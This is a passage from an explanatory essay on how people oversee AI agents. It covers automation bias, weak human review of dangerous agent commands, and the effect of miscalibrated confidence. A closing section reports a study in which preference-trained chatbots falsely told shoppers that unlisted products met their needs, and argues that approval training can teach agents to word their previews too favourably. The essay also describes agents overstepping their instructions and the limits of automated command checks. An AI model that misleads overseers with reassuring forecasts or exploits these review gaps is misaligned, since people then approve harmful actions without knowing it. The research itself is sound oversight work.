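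The physicians' reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Only half the cases in the flawed-advice group came with an error, so the effect in those cases was presumably about twice as large. If those cases account for the whole gap and were of average difficulty, the physicians still put the right diagnosis first in roughly 62% of them, either because they resisted the bad advice or because they never read it.

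Attention explains less here than in the joystick task. The physicians had more than twelve minutes per case and nothing else to monitor. They had no instrument on the screen to check ChatGPT against, so they could only find an error by reasoning through the case themselves.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so a trial in which all the planted errors came from an AI can't show that people defer more to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment that supports this objection. Physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. The explanation makes little difference to how much harm a false preview does, but the experiment suggests that reminding overseers that a preview came from a machine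 won't protect them much. Qazi and colleagues' trial also can't show whether the 20-hour course helped, because every participant had taken it.

### Worse than with good advice, or worse than alone?

The mammogram and ChatGPT experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, so the differences they report combine the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice. The inexperienced radiologists' accuracy was about 60 percentage points lower with a wrong suggestion than with a right one. If they would have graded 50% of the images correctly alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 30 points and right suggestions raised it by 30. If they would have graded 70% correctly alone, wrong suggestions lowered it by 50 points and right suggestions raised it by only 10.

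A hospital deciding whether to use such a system needs to know which of these is true. The threshold from the catch-rate model applies here too, with the suggestion's accuracy in place of the revealing rate. To help on average, the suggestions would have to be right just over half the time if unaided accuracy is 50%, and about 84% of the time if it is 70%.

Skitka's students and the breast-screening readers both did clearly worse than people without the aid on the problems it missed. The fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind experiment also did worse with a wrong verdict than with no help, by about 16 points. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) had 94 student and qualified radiographers judge X-rays of arms and hands, first alone and then with an AI's heatmap and diagnosis. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only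 12 of the 21 examinations in this study. Its feedback improved accuracy except when it was wrong or when students were looking at images that showed an injury or disease. The radiographers had already committed to an answer before they saw the feedback, which may have made them harder to sway.

So wrong advice does more harm than just withholding good advice, though how much more varies a lot between tasks. People's unaided performance can also change. Sánchez reports a study of 19 endoscopists in Poland, who found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% of unassisted ones afterwards. Other things may have changed over those months, but if AI caused the drop, a company that measured its overseers' unaided skill once and kept using that figure would gradually come to overrate them.

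People can also fail to notice when advice is right. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. AI has helped much more in breast screening, where a large Swedish trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can easily inspect a marked spot on an image, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, though nobody has tested this explanation directly. By that reasoning, a preview that reads "No active project affected" is hard to check in the same way as a diagnosis. It would be easier to check if it named the three folders most likely to be in use.

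Some failures of an automated aid are invisible to everyone who uses it. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians see such alerts one patient at a time, so they can't see the overall pattern. An overseer who approves one cleanup a week has much the same problem.

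### Approving an agent's commands

The closest evidence on AI agents comes from Anthropic, which was evaluating its own product. In August 2026, it was about to make "auto mode" the default for many users of Claude Code. In this mode, a separate model checks the agent's commands so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic therefore had an interest in showing that people are bad at reviewing commands themselves.

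The company had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one routine permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

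The testers had no code of their own to lose, and nothing dangerous would have run whatever they clicked. People protecting their own projects may check more carefully. The fall from 17% to 5% may also be partly because people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. Still, we would expect such a fall under the attention account for someone whose real task is writing code and whose previous 50 prompts were all harmless.

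By Anthropic's counts, these testers would also have added little as a second check. The automated check let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands that the check missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise, which is the unfavourable case in the catch-rate model.

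The comparison leaves out false alarms. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little unless we know how many harmless commands the check also blocks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for an earlier version, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real commands from the company's staff. That version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant, so a user who did read the prompt would have an advantage over the check in these cases.

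Data from ordinary use agree with the experiment but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode and may choose differently for risky work. Many commands also never reach a person, since 62% of users have at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

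The rejection rates, 39% for plans and 3% for single commands, don't measure how many errors people catch. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who rejects 3% of commands will reject 30 of the 1,000, and the dangerous one may not be among them. The 3% is more useful as a baseline for the experiment. If the paid testers rejected harmless commands about as often as ordinary users reject commands in general, then a tester who had answered 50 prompts and caught 5% of dangerous commands was barely distinguishing them from harmless ones. The 39% can't be used as a baseline in this way because the experiment planted no errors in plans.

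A permission prompt also differs from a preview because it shows the command itself, without a forecast of its effects. The testers had to work out the consequences themselves, but they saw no false reassurance. A true line such as "this deletes the customer database" would probably have raised the 13.6%, and a false one such as "this removes temporary files" could have lowered it further. Anthropic guards its automated check against false assurances by removing the agent's own messages from what the check reads, so that the agent can't argue its way to approval. When the company tried including those messages and the results of the agent's earlier commands, the check became worse at catching agents that overstepped. An overseer who decides from a preview relies on the kind of text that Anthropic withholds from its check.

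## What does the stated confidence of a forecast do to the person reading it?

Attaching a probability to a preview can reduce false reassurance, but only if the probability is roughly right or the reader knows how to correct it. If the line about 412 files came with a 60% chance that no active project is affected, the employee would have a reason to look harder before clicking approve.

### Two agents with the same record

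Suppose two agents preview the same ten cleanups of the shared drive and forecast each time that no project will lose anything. Both are right seven times out of ten, and they differ only in the probability they attach to their forecasts.

| Cleanup | Calibrated agent | Overconfident agent | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 95% | No harm |
| 2 | 83% | 95% | No harm |
| 3 | 83% | 95% | No harm |
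| 4 | 83% | 95% | No harm |
| 5 | 83% | 95% | No harm |
| 6 | 83% | 95% | Harm |
| 7 | 50% | 85% | No harm |
| 8 | 50% | 85% | No harm |
| 9 | 50% | 85% | Harm |
| 10 | 50% | 85% | Harm |

The calibrated agent forecasts an 83% chance of being right six times and is right five times. It forecasts a 50% chance four times and is right twice. The overconfident agent separates the safer cleanups from the riskier ones equally well, but all its numbers are too high.

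An overseer might approve any cleanup that the agent says is more than 80% likely to be harmless, which is sensible if a harmful cleanup loses the company four times as much as a harmless one gains. With the calibrated agent, the overseer approves six cleanups, and the company gains five units and loses four. With the overconfident agent, the overseer approves all ten, and the company gains seven units and loses twelve, so refusing everything would have been better. If an underconfident agent said 70% and 40%, the overseer would refuse all ten, and the company would miss the net gain of one unit it gets with the calibrated agent.

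The overconfident agent's numbers still contain the information the overseer needs, because an overseer who raised the bar to 90% would approve the same six cleanups as with the calibrated agent. In practice, the outcome depends on whether people discover that they need a different bar and move it by the right amount.

### When the stated number is wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, slightly better than the 65% that people managed alone. The groups, of 42 people each, differed only in the AI's average stated confidence.

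| Average stated confidence | How often people adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 |

When the AI's stated confidence was ten points too high or too low, people lost about two-fifths of the benefit of having the AI. They followed more of the overconfident AI's mistakes and rejected more of the underconfident AI's good answers.

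Few of them noticed that their AI's stated confidence was wrong. When asked whether it was underconfident, overconfident or about right, only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident AI answered correctly, slightly worse than random guessing. Most thought the confidence was about right. They had little chance of finding out, because they had seen only ten practice photographs and nobody had told them the correct answers. Even with the answers, ten photographs would have been far too few. If an AI claims 80% confidence and is right 70% of the time, it takes about 84 outcomes for the gap to reach twice its standard error. An overseer who approves one cleanup a week would need more than a year and a half to see that many.

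In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told 126 new participants whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them the correct answers during practice. About three-quarters now described the miscalibration correctly, but their results hardly changed. Accuracy rose by 8.0 points with the overconfident AI and 7.0 with the underconfident one, compared with 12.5 with the calibrated one. People who knew their AI was overconfident followed fewer of its mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers.

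The people with the underconfident AI responded even less sensibly. They had read that the AI was right more often than it claimed, which is a reason to follow it more. But they trusted its predictions less than people who hadn't been told this, and they adopted its advice about as often as before. They seem to have treated miscalibration as a general fault in the AI rather than an error they could correct for. A label such as "this agent is overconfident" may therefore help an overseer less than a translation into numbers, such as "when this agent says 95%, it is right about 83% of the time". Li and colleagues didn't test such a translation.

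### Learning what a number is worth

People can learn for themselves how an AI's stated confidence relates to its accuracy if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots and its confidence. Participants then said whether they thought the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue. After each of 50 trials, participants learned whether they had judged correctly.

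| The AI's confidence | Participants correct, trials 1–10 | Participants correct, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

The overconfident AI typically stated about 88% confidence when it was right and 50% when it was wrong, so participants did best by treating anything below about 75% as a warning. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. Reversed confidence was harder to interpret, and 44% of the group that saw it never did much better than guessing.

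The experiment made learning easy. The AI's confidence separated its right and wrong answers so well that an ideal judge could have scored 97%. Participants also got feedback immediately, whether or not they had accepted the AI's answer. The overseer of the shared drive rarely gets feedback that prompt or complete.

Feedback also matters when people judge an AI by its arguments instead of a number. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the accurate chatbot 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, participants were no less likely to follow the chatbot that was always wrong. It persuaded them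 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

The most encouraging result comes from a task that people do well unaided. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 132 people to identify everyday objects, such as a bear or a bicycle, in distorted images. An AI marked its guesses in darker green the more confident it was, and participants saw the right answer after every image. Their scores came close to the best possible from combining their own answers with the AI's, and they improved even when the AI was less accurate than they were. The researchers attribute these results to the feedback, the familiar task, and having participants rate their own confidence each time.

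Steyvers and Kumar (2024) add in their review, *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, that people can sometimes judge an AI without feedback by watching how it does on cases where they are sure of the answer. The employee could do this with folders they know well. If the agent gives 95% to deleting a folder that the employee's team uses every day, they learn something about how reliable its 95% is. They would still know little about how the agent performs on the finance folder, where they need it more.

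### What current models report

The experiments on learning assume that the stated confidence varies in a useful way, but for some current models it hardly varies. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports an audit in which models answered questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. When the evidence was hard to find, GPT-5.6 Sol rated 118 of 123 answers at 90 or above, with an average of 98, and 81% of those 118 were right. By these figures, a reviewer who checked only the answers rated below 90 would have caught four of the model's 26 errors. Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely and was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find.

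Other tests also show large differences between models. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that all eight models it tested on questions combining text and images were overconfident, by 10 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by almost 60 for the worst. More confident answers were generally more accurate, so the ratings could help sort outputs for auditing, but overseers shouldn't read them as probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, newer models weren't always better than older ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident. An overseer who has learned how often an agent is right when it states 90% confidence may therefore have to relearn this after an upgrade.

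Reversed confidence also occurs outside the laboratory. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on guessing a writer's age from a text and found that three were more confident when they were wrong. If a company using one of those three had sent only the low-confidence answers to a person for review, that person would have tended to see the correct answers and miss the errors. This was one small task, and nothing suggests that reversal is common, but reversed confidence is the error that people found hardest to unlearn.

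How a model is asked for its confidence affects its answer. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes a model that faced deliberately uncertain situations. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, and in 80% when it had to pick a number on a scale. Confidence also depends on whose answer the model is rating. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports the confidence that models gave to each of four options when only one could be right, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. They added up to between 135% and 243% when the answers appeared to come from the user, and to between 198% and 315% when they appeared to be the model's own, depending on how confidence was measured. An agent rating its own preview is like the model rating its own answers. Presenting the preview as someone else's work might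 remove some of the excess confidence, though evidently not all of it.

### What readers infer from the wording

Most previews give no numerical confidence, so the overseer has to infer the agent's confidence from its prose. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how far readers' confidence in a model's answers differs from the model's own. For each answer, they calculated the model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. Readers saw only the answer and the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

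The models' internal confidence contained usable information about their errors, but readers didn't get it from the models' explanations. Internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on exam questions and 0.78 for GPT-4o on trivia. Readers' estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

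Longer explanations made readers more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", a difference that could be due to chance. On this evidence, an agent that added two paragraphs of reasons to the line about 412 files would probably get more approvals, whether or not the reasons were good.

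"I am not sure" lowered readers' estimates of how likely the model was to be right, and "I am sure" raised them. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at picking out errors. Readers' own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, because they seldom knew enough to replace a wrong answer with a right one. An overseer may be better placed, since they can refuse a doubtful cleanup without knowing which files the agent should have chosen.

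These models are several generations old, and the gap may have changed. More recent work still finds confident wording attached to wrong answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends this finding from English to French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. In a question-answering study, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's confidence did little to predict whether people switched to its answer, and that the quality of its explanation strongly affected how much influence the confidence had.

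More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each participant saw either one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, shading behind each word, or no uncertainty information. The shading made people agree with the AI more often, perhaps because unshaded words looked as if someone had checked them. Scores for each step led people to do fewer web searches and click fewer of the links provided. They may have treated reading the scores as a form of checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

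A number can also change how people see the evidence beside it. In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) gave 214 university teachers the same student paper to grade, along with an invented report from an AI-text detector. Teachers whose report showed an 87% detection rate rated the paper's originality, language and logical structure lower than those whose report showed 7%. The experiment used a single paper and an extreme contrast, but a paper's logic is the same whoever wrote it, so the number influenced judgments it had no bearing on. Similarly, an employee who sees "95% safe" above a list of files may find the list more reassuring, and their check of the list would then not be independent of the number.

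### Weather, buses and hurricanes

Other forecasters have had to show uncertainty to the public for decades, and researchers have tested their displays more thoroughly than any approval screen. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) had participants play the manager of a road maintenance company. Each night they decided whether to pay to salt the roads or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. Some saw only the forecast low temperature, some also saw the probability of freezing, and some got a recommendation to salt or not.

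People who saw the probability made better decisions. They salted more often when it was needed and less often when it wasn't, and they trusted the forecasts more. When the forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only a temperature grew reluctant to act on them, and seeing the probability reduced that reluctance. One likely reason is that a freezing night looks like a mistake after a forecast of 2°C but not after a 30% chance of frost. A recommendation alone didn't help, but a recommendation together with the probability gave the best results. For the shared drive, that suggests showing the chance of harm along with "approve" or "refuse".

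Bus passengers face a similar choice, because arriving early wastes time and arriving late means missing the bus. A quantile dotplot shows the predicted arrival time as dots stacked along a time axis, each standing for an equally likely outcome. With 20 dots, each represents a 5% chance, so passengers can work out their chance of missing the bus just by counting. If three dots lie to the left of the seven-minute mark, a passenger who reaches the stop in seven minutes has a 15% chance of having missed the bus.

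Kay and colleagues introduced the quantile dotplot for bus forecasts in *When (ish) is My Bus?* (2016) and showed that people read probabilities from it more consistently than from a smooth curve. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018), Fernandes and colleagues tested whether such displays also improved decisions, paying participants according to how well they timed their departures. People who saw a 50-dot plot earned on average 97% of what a perfect decision maker would have earned, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw no uncertainty, and their choices varied less. Verbal statements of the uncertainty worked less well.

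People often misread one of the best-known displays of uncertainty, the cone that widens ahead of the storm on US National Hurricane Center maps. The Center bases the cone's width on its own past forecast errors, so that the centre of the storm should stay inside about two-thirds of the time. The cone doesn't show the storm's size. Broad and colleagues (2007) studied Florida's 2004 hurricane season in *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida* and found that many people focused on the line down the middle or took the cone's edge as the limit of the danger. Hurricane Charley came ashore that year well south of the line but inside the cone.

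In laboratory experiments, Ruginski and colleagues (2016) found that people who saw the hurricane forecast cone tended to think the storm would grow as it travelled. A map of many possible tracks reduces that mistake, but Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) found that people expected more damage at a place if one of the drawn tracks happened to run through it. These experiments tested what people understood and how much damage they expected, not whether they made better decisions about leaving. They show that readers can mistake an accurate picture of uncertainty for information about something else, such as size or damage. A reader could similarly take "Up to 40 files may matter" as an estimate of how bad the harm would be, when the number expressed the agent's uncertainty.

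### Warnings that come to nothing

Even when an agent honestly reports a probability of harm, harm usually won't follow. If the agent warns whenever the chance exceeds 20%, most of its warnings may be false alarms even though every one was justified. Pilots who get many false conflict alerts may respond to them more slowly, and years of weather warnings can have a similar effect on the public.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas of the United States by the share of their tornado warnings that were false alarms. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where that share was higher. An increase of one standard deviation in the share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. The comparison can't prove that people had stopped heeding warnings, since areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the researchers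 couldn't adjust for, but it uses actual casualties rather than questionnaire answers.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) returned to the road-salting task and varied how often the advice to salt proved unnecessary. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, and slightly lowering the rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing improved both decisions and willingness to follow the advice. A company whose agent warns too often might therefore benefit more from showing the probability behind each warning than from cutting a few warnings, if the agent's probabilities are as good as a weather service's.

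### How much of the assessment to show

Showing people an accurate probability can have a drawback, because they work less when the number is confident. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; latest version August 2026) offers a way to work out how much to disclose. Let $x$ be the AI's assessment of the probability that the answer is "true", and $V(x)$ the chance that a person classifies the case correctly after seeing $x$. Someone who simply copied the AI would be right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$, so the person adds something wherever $V(x)$ is higher than that. The method assumes that the assessments are calibrated and that people respond to the probability itself, regardless of how the AI arrived at it.

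The shape of $V$ then determines how much to show. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people were right about 73% of the time when they saw an assessment of 0.24 and 79% of the time when they saw 0.81. If half the statements have each assessment, showing the exact figures gives an average accuracy of 76%. Replacing both figures with their average, about 0.53, gives roughly 63%. Showing the exact figures is better whenever $V$ is convex, meaning it curves upwards like a bowl, as it did here. If confident assessments made people stop thinking, $V$ could dip at the ends, and it might then be better to withhold some detail. Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier study by Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI assessments cut people's effort by nearly 40% and made their final decisions worse.

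About 1,500 people took part in the first stage, which measured $V$ using assessments from GPT-4o. The second stage tested five policies on new participants. GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time.

| What the person saw | Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment | The person, always | 68.9% |
| The exact assessment | The person, always | 72.3% |
| One of three coarse levels | The person, always | 72.5% |
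| No assessment | The AI when confident, otherwise the person | 74.7% |
| The exact assessment | The AI when confident, otherwise the person | 74.9% |

Seeing the AI's assessment improved people's decisions by about 3.5 points, and three levels of confidence worked as well as an exact percentage. But people who saw the assessment still did slightly worse than the AI alone. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was undecided, though this did little harm to what they found out. The main problem was that they trusted their own research too much. Of the statements they marked as definitely false, 29% were true.

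This seems to contradict the experiments in which people followed an AI too readily, but these participants had learned that the assessments were calibrated, could look up the statement online, and saw the right answer each time. People who read only prose have none of these aids. Overseers could rely on a forecast too much or too little, depending on how much they think they know about the drive.

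Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right 86.4% of the time when it could search the web. If people responded to its assessments as they had to GPT-4o's, letting them make every decision would lower accuracy to 83.0%. The best policy would have people decide 13.9% of the statements and would reach 86.7%, only 0.3 percentage points better than the model alone.

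The calibration requirement is harder to meet on the shared drive. A designer with a record of assessments and outcomes can correct the numbers before anyone sees them, and Agarwal and colleagues had tens of thousands of labelled statements with which to do this. The company has outcomes only for the cleanups it approved, so it can correct the agent's 95% forecasts from experience but has little evidence for correcting the 50% forecasts.

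### The uncertainty that never reaches the screen

A display shows whatever probabilities the forecaster supplies. The weather service can check its probabilities against a thermometer every morning, and its 30% chance of frost is based on decades of such checks. An agent that doesn't know about the quarterly script has no such record and no reason to doubt its forecast. If it drew a quantile dotplot of the consequences, all 20 dots could fall on "no active project affected", and the employee would read the plot correctly and still approve the deletion.

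Even a well-calibrated agent may be poor at telling which of its forecasts are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model with a well-calibrated confidence signal and an error rate of 25%. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to discard more than half of its correct ones.

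## Does training on human approval teach a system to forecast favourably?

Developers commonly train AI systems on people's preferences, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If an agent's training rewarded the previews people liked best, the agent may leave the quarterly script out of its preview even when it has found the script in the access log.

In the standard version of RLHF, the model writes two responses to the same request and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate network that scores responses by how much people would like them. They then train the original model to produce responses that score highly. Another method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model directly on the choices, without a reward model. Either way, the model learns from raters' judgments, which they usually make before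 the response has had any consequences.

### Why a reassuring preview earns a better rating

Suppose that during training, raters compare two previews of the same cleanup of the shared drive. One reads "412 unused files removed, no active project affected", and the other reads "412 files unchanged for a year removed, some may still be in use". A harmless cleanup has a value of 1 to the company, and a harmful one has a value of −4. Raters put the chance of harm at 2% after reading the reassuring preview and 15% after reading the cautious one, so they expect values of 0.90 and 0.25 respectively.

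Theorists usually assume that a rater prefers response A to response B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(G_A-G_B)}}$$

where $G_A$ and $G_B$ are how good the two responses look and $\beta$ is how consistently the rater picks the better-looking one. With $\beta = 3$, the reassuring preview wins about 88% of the time. The agent would delete the same 412 files in both cases, so the raters are responding only to the wording. Training on their choices makes that wording more common, whether or not it is true.

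An agent can learn to forecast favourably without intending to, because its previews vary between attempts and training strengthens the variations that raters preferred. The ratings alone wouldn't show whether its forecasts had become too optimistic or it was wording accurate estimates too favourably.

The pressure to forecast favourably depends on what raters can check. If they open the list and count 430 files, they will mark down a preview that gave a different number, so training should teach the agent to count correctly. They can't check what colleagues will need next quarter, so on that point training rewards whatever sounds good. Raters who approve without reading put no pressure on the wording, since they would approve any preview. An agent could therefore become reliable only on the parts of a preview that people check, and its accuracy about the file count might lead people to trust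 what it says about the finance report.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe this problem as a difference between two quantities. Let $z$ be what a person believes after talking to an AI system, $s$ the actual state of the world, and $U(s,z)$ how well things turn out for someone who acts on $z$ when the world is in state $s$. In slightly simplified notation, the foresight value is

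$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot|z)}\,[U(s,z)]$$

where $b(\cdot|z)$ is the person's own belief about the world after the conversation. The hindsight value is

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim W}\,[U(s,z)]$$

where $W$ is a world model's prediction of the state, made without using what the AI told the person.

The person's beliefs determine both what they do and how well they expect it to go, and both affect the foresight value. An AI system can therefore raise the foresight value by helping the person decide well or by making them too optimistic. Only helping them decide well raises the hindsight value.

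A shopper needs an 8K television and is looking at one whose listing doesn't give the resolution, but which has a 30% chance of being 8K. Buying it is worth 1 if it is 8K and −1 if it isn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. If an assistant assures the shopper that it is 8K, and the shopper becomes 90% sure, buying has a foresight value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and a hindsight value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the assistant admits that it doesn't know, the shopper buys nothing and both values are 0. The unfounded assurance therefore gets the higher rating when ratings are based on foresight, but the lower one when they are based on hindsight.

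RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) puts this into practice. After the conversation, a real or simulated person decides what to do, a world model simulates the outcome, and the rater gives feedback only after seeing it. Because the outcome is simulated, the rater can learn about a bad purchase without anyone suffering from it.

The simulation has to reach far enough ahead to include the harm. A simulation of the month after the cleanup could end before the quarterly script runs. If each week counts 90% as much as the week before, a 13-week simulation leaves out up to 25% of the value at stake, and a 26-week simulation leaves out up to 6%.

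### A shopping assistant trained on satisfaction

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise people on purchases, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer with one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, chooses one of three products or buys nothing. The chatbot can read a table of the products' features, but the customer has to ask the chatbot about them. Some entries in the table are marked "not specified".

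The researchers scored how well each customer did and called this score true utility. A purchase that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, stood in for the human raters during training. It played the customer, compared conversations with two stores' chatbots and picked the store with the better service. Its choice matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios checked, so it was a reasonable substitute in this simple task.

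After Llama-2-7B was trained on immediate feedback, its satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. In one conversation, the customer wanted the cheapest 8K television. Three televisions were available, and two were listed as 8K, at $1,860 and $1,438. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended the third, at $1,010, and assured the customer that it was 8K, though the product table gave no resolution for it.

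The utility of −0.71 came from proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which the chatbot keeps writing new replies and learns from the reward model's scores. Utility was −0.51 with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of choices. The chatbot may therefore have had fewer chances to discover what pleased the rater.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online. Each went through one of ten shopping scenarios with a Llama-3-8B chatbot that had been trained either on immediate feedback or with simulated outcomes. They decided what to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

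| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that only collected ratings at the end of each conversation would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot, and the ratings wouldn't have helped it find the customers who had been misled. With the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, people's first ratings had no detectable relation to how well they had done, although a relation was detectable with the other chatbot.

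The shoppers weren't spending their own money, and the chatbot's replies came from a prepared set. The study also included no chatbot without either kind of training, so it can't show how much of the gap arose because immediate feedback did harm and how much because simulated outcomes helped. The results with simulated customers suggest that both contributed, since the customers' utility fell during training on immediate feedback and rose during training with simulated outcomes.

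Training on shopping conversations also affected the model's performance on other tasks. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on a test of recognising made-up answers to questions fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback, but was 58% after training with simulated outcomes.

These chatbots made claims about products, and customers forecast for themselves what owning one would be like. An agent that previews a cleanup writes the forecast itself, so it can raise expectations more directly. The experiment makes it plausible that approval training would shape such previews, but Liang and colleagues didn't test them.

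### Can the AI simulate its own outcomes?

Liang and colleagues argue that the same model can give advice and simulate the results, circular as that sounds, provided the simulation doesn't depend on what the AI told the customer. A developer can do this by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The simulator may still make mistakes, but the chatbot can't change them by what it tells the customer. To test this, the researchers had Llama-2-7B simulate the outcomes for its own training with PPO.

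| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by Llama-2-7B itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

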